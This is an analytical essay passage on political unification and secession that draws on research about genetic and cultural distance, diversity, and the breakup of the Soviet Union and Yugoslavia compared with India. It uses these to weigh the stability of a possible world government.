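Autonomy can also prepare a region for independence by giving it leaders, a budget and a police force. In a 2010 model that Spolaore summarises, more autonomy reduces the desire to secede only where regions are already very autonomous. In a centralised country, a little more autonomy may encourage regions to secede. A world government limited to climate change, war and pandemics would start with very autonomous members, which is the safer position in this model.

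### What similar and different peoples fight over

Differences in values can make some kinds of conflict more likely and others less likely. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013), in *War and Relatedness*, imagine two people in a room with a chicken sandwich, a ham sandwich and one television. If they have the same tastes, they may fight over a sandwich but will agree on what to watch. If their tastes differ, they can each have the sandwich they like, but they may fight over what to watch.

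Spolaore and Wacziarg argue that similar populations are more likely to want the same land and oil, which one country can control only by excluding others. Laws and official languages apply to everyone under the same government, so people are more likely to fight over them when their preferences differ. They therefore expected similar populations to fight more wars between states, since those wars have mostly been about territory and resources.

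They tested this with wars and lesser armed conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. They measured relatedness by genetic distance, which indicates how long ago two populations shared ancestors. The genes involved change at random and are unrelated to aggression. Related populations tend to have inherited similar languages, customs and preferences, so genetic distance is a rough measure of cultural difference.

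More closely related populations fought each other more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the genetic distance between two populations lowered their chance of ever having been in conflict by about 24 per cent. The result held after controlling for trade, democracy and other factors, including distance and shared borders, which matter because neighbours are often related and have more opportunities to fight. In the later version, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016) add that rulers have more reason to conquer people like their own, because they will be easier to govern.

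If this is right, growing differences between countries weaken the case for a world government. They make it harder to agree on common laws, and they make wars between separate states somewhat less likely, so a common government would have fewer wars to prevent. But the study counts conflicts, not deaths. One war between nuclear powers could do more harm than all the others combined, and a government that prevented it might be worth having despite many disagreements over its laws.

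### When ethnic groups also have different values

Within countries, diversity by itself seems to do little harm. *Breakdowns of social consensus* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg, 2016) compared ethnic diversity with cultural diversity, meaning the chance that two people give different answers to a question about values. The two were unrelated. Germany and South Korea have little ethnic diversity but a lot of disagreement about values, while Pakistan and Egypt are the other way round.

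On average, differences between a country's ethnic groups accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the variation in its people's values. Two groups of equal size would differ by about that much if 55.5 per cent of one and 44.5 per cent of the other answered yes to a yes-or-no question. Ethnic diversity alone had no effect on civil conflict, and cultural diversity seemed, if anything, to reduce it. Conflict was more likely where ethnicity and values overlapped, with an increase of one standard deviation in the overlap raising the probability of civil conflict by 17 per cent.

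For a world government, the equivalent measure is the share of variation in values that lies between nations. Most estimates put it between 2 and 20 per cent, so nationality would probably divide the world's population by values more sharply than ethnicity divides a typical country's. This overlap between nationality and values grows when countries' values diverge. The comparison with ethnicity is rough because the studies asked different questions, but it suggests that disagreement within nations would help hold a world government together. People with political allies abroad and opponents at home would have less reason to secede with their compatriots.

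Overlap is only one influence on whether states break up. *The Stability and Breakup of Nations* (Desmet, Le Breton and colleagues, 2011) applied the trade-off between shared costs and cultural differences to Europe. In its model, the Basque Country was the region most inclined to secede, followed by Scotland and Sardinia. Austria and Switzerland were among the pairs of countries most inclined to merge, as were Denmark and Norway. The model could also meet the fairly demanding test of accounting for the breakup of Yugoslavia and the way it unfolded.

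None of those three regions has left its state, and neither pair has merged. Scots voted against independence by 55 to 45 per cent in 2014. The model measures where the pressure to separate or merge is greatest, but whether either happens depends on politics and law.

### The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and India

The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, both multinational states, broke up in the early 1990s, while India, which is at least as diverse, did not.

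| | Soviet Union | Yugoslavia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 290 million in 1991 | 23 million in 1991 | 1.48 billion now |
| Largest group | Russians, 51% | Serbs, 36% | Hindi speakers, 44% |
| First broadly free elections | In the republics, 1990 | In the republics, 1990 | Nationwide, 1951–52 |
| Result | 15 countries | 7 countries, counting Kosovo | Still one country |

Yugoslavia had the smallest population of the three, and the Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks who fought there spoke much the same language. They fought largely over land, as Spolaore and Wacziarg would expect of similar peoples.

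The political scientists Alfred Stepan, Juan Linz and Yogendra Yadav call India a "state-nation". Such a state asks its people to be loyal to common institutions but lets them keep other identities, while a traditional nation-state encourages them to share one culture. From 1956, India redrew most of its internal borders to give the larger language groups their own states. The government planned to make Hindi the only official language of the union in 1965, but kept English too after deadly protests in the Tamil-speaking south. The main Tamil party had by then dropped its demand for independence, and in 1967 it won control of its state's government.

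Stepan and Linz had earlier stressed the order in which countries hold national and regional elections. India's first free elections covered the whole country, so politicians who wanted national power had to build national parties. In Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, the first broadly free elections took place in the separate republics, and Yugoslavia never held a free federal one. The winners in the republics owed their positions to local voters and could gain by opposing the central government.

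Federalism may have made these breakups easier. Spolaore cites scholars who argue that both states had given their republics the institutions they needed to become independent. The Soviet constitution even gave the Soviet republics a right to secede. India's states have fewer powers, and the national parliament can change their borders by ordinary law.

Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union also broke up for reasons that had little to do with values. In 1989, prices in Yugoslavia rose more than tenfold, and people in Slovenia, its richest republic, resented paying for much poorer regions. In March 1991, about three-quarters of those who took part in a Soviet referendum voted to keep a reformed union, but six of the 15 republics boycotted it. Hardliners attempted a coup in August, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of December, though people's values can hardly have changed that much in nine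 months.

India's success also owes something to force and to an earlier separation. The partition of 1947 divided British India into India and Pakistan, largely along religious lines. Hundreds of thousands of people died, perhaps many more, and around 15 million fled. India has since fought separatists in several regions, most persistently in Kashmir. In 1966 its air force bombed the Indian town of Aizawl to put down a rebellion by the Mizo people. The rebels made peace 20 years later, after India offered them a state within India, and their leader became the state's chief minister.

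Three cases are too few to establish what holds states together, but they show that a very diverse state can survive. A world government would start out more like Yugoslavia than India in one important way, because its members would already have their own elected leaders, parliaments and armies. A worldwide election would come after many national ones, and politicians could build careers by opposing the world government from the first day.

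### Whether unification is coming anyway

Some scholars of international relations expect the world to unite politically despite its disagreements. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt guessed that this would take about 200 years.

Wendt's argument starts from people's desire to be recognised as equals with rights and as members of distinct groups, for which they will sometimes risk their lives. A group that others treat as inferior will keep resisting. The dominant group is not satisfied either, because recognition from people it looks down on means little to it. States therefore tend to recognise each other as equals and to cooperate against aggressors. But no one's recognition is secure while any state can withdraw it, so Wendt thinks the process will end only when a world state can enforce equal recognition.

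In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) combine this argument with several others. They think humanity's risk of extinction will eventually fall if countries unite, because a united world would be less likely to have great-power wars or arms races in nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI. They argue that nuclear weapons give states a reason to accept joint control, and that trade and the spread of democracy make war less attractive.

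Jebari and Adler predict a "world system of governance", which could be a single world state or a union of separate states like the European Union. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that even a union is possible. He argues that powerful states use international institutions for their own ends, so other states will not submit to them, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the rest. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, cyberattacks and space-based weapons have made oceans less of a barrier. That might make conquest easier, but it does not show that states would unite willingly.

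World trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. Over the same period, membership of the United Nations rose from 132 states to 193. Some of the new members were old countries that joined late, but many were former colonies or parts of states that had broken up. Alesina and Spolaore, in *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, expect trade to increase the number of countries, because a small country that can sell to the whole world does not need a large home market. Trade may therefore increase the demand for common rules while making it easier for countries to do without a common government.

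Neither argument explains how a united world would handle diverging values. Wendt's world state could recognise Pakistanis and Australians as equals and still have to choose one asylum law for both. The desire for recognition may also lead people to seek separate states. Scottish and Catalan nationalists already have the same individual rights as their fellow citizens, but many want the world to recognise their nation as a state.

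Jebari and Adler ask whether a united world would last, but they mostly report that the theorists who predict one expect it to be stable. One of these theorists, Francis Fukuyama, expects liberal democracy to become universal because he thinks it satisfies human needs best. That would remove some disagreements, but democracies still disagree about taxes, religion and borders, and Britain was still a democracy when it left the European Union.

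### Holding people in by force

A government can also last because people cannot leave. Spolaore models a union of three equal regions whose policies suit only the central one. Suppose the union saves each person $100 a year. People in the two outer regions would gain by leaving once its policies cost them more than $100 each, and the union stops being worthwhile overall at $150. If the regions fight over secession, the outer two have a 50 per cent chance of breaking away when the cost is $150. When the cost is $300, three times what each person saves, their chance is 80 per cent, so the union would still survive one time in five.

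Dictators tend to want unions that are too large, because they gain from taxing more people and can ignore most of their subjects' wishes. In the models Spolaore reviews, this is true of any ruler who needs the support of less than half the population. Greater democracy therefore tends to break up large states, as it helped break up the Soviet Union. A world government held together by dictatorship might last for centuries, but it would not represent the outer regions, whose people would neither have authorised it nor be able to control it. Wendt would not expect it to last, since his argument requires people to accept the world state's use of force as legitimate.

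Democracies have also used force against secession, as the United States did in 1861 and India did against the Mizos. It is harder to say whether these governments represent the people they prevent from leaving. They come closer to doing so when those people can vote freely, organise and win changes, as the Mizos eventually did. Canada has gone further, with its Supreme Court ruling in 1998 that Quebec could not secede unilaterally, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for independence on a clear question.

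A world constitution could include the same rule. People would then have some choice about staying, and the government would have a reason to treat minorities well. But a coal-exporting region might leave only to escape the carbon tax, while its emissions continued to harm everyone else. The remaining members could respond without force by taxing its exports according to the carbon emitted in making them, as the European Union began to do with imported steel, cement and some other goods in 2026.
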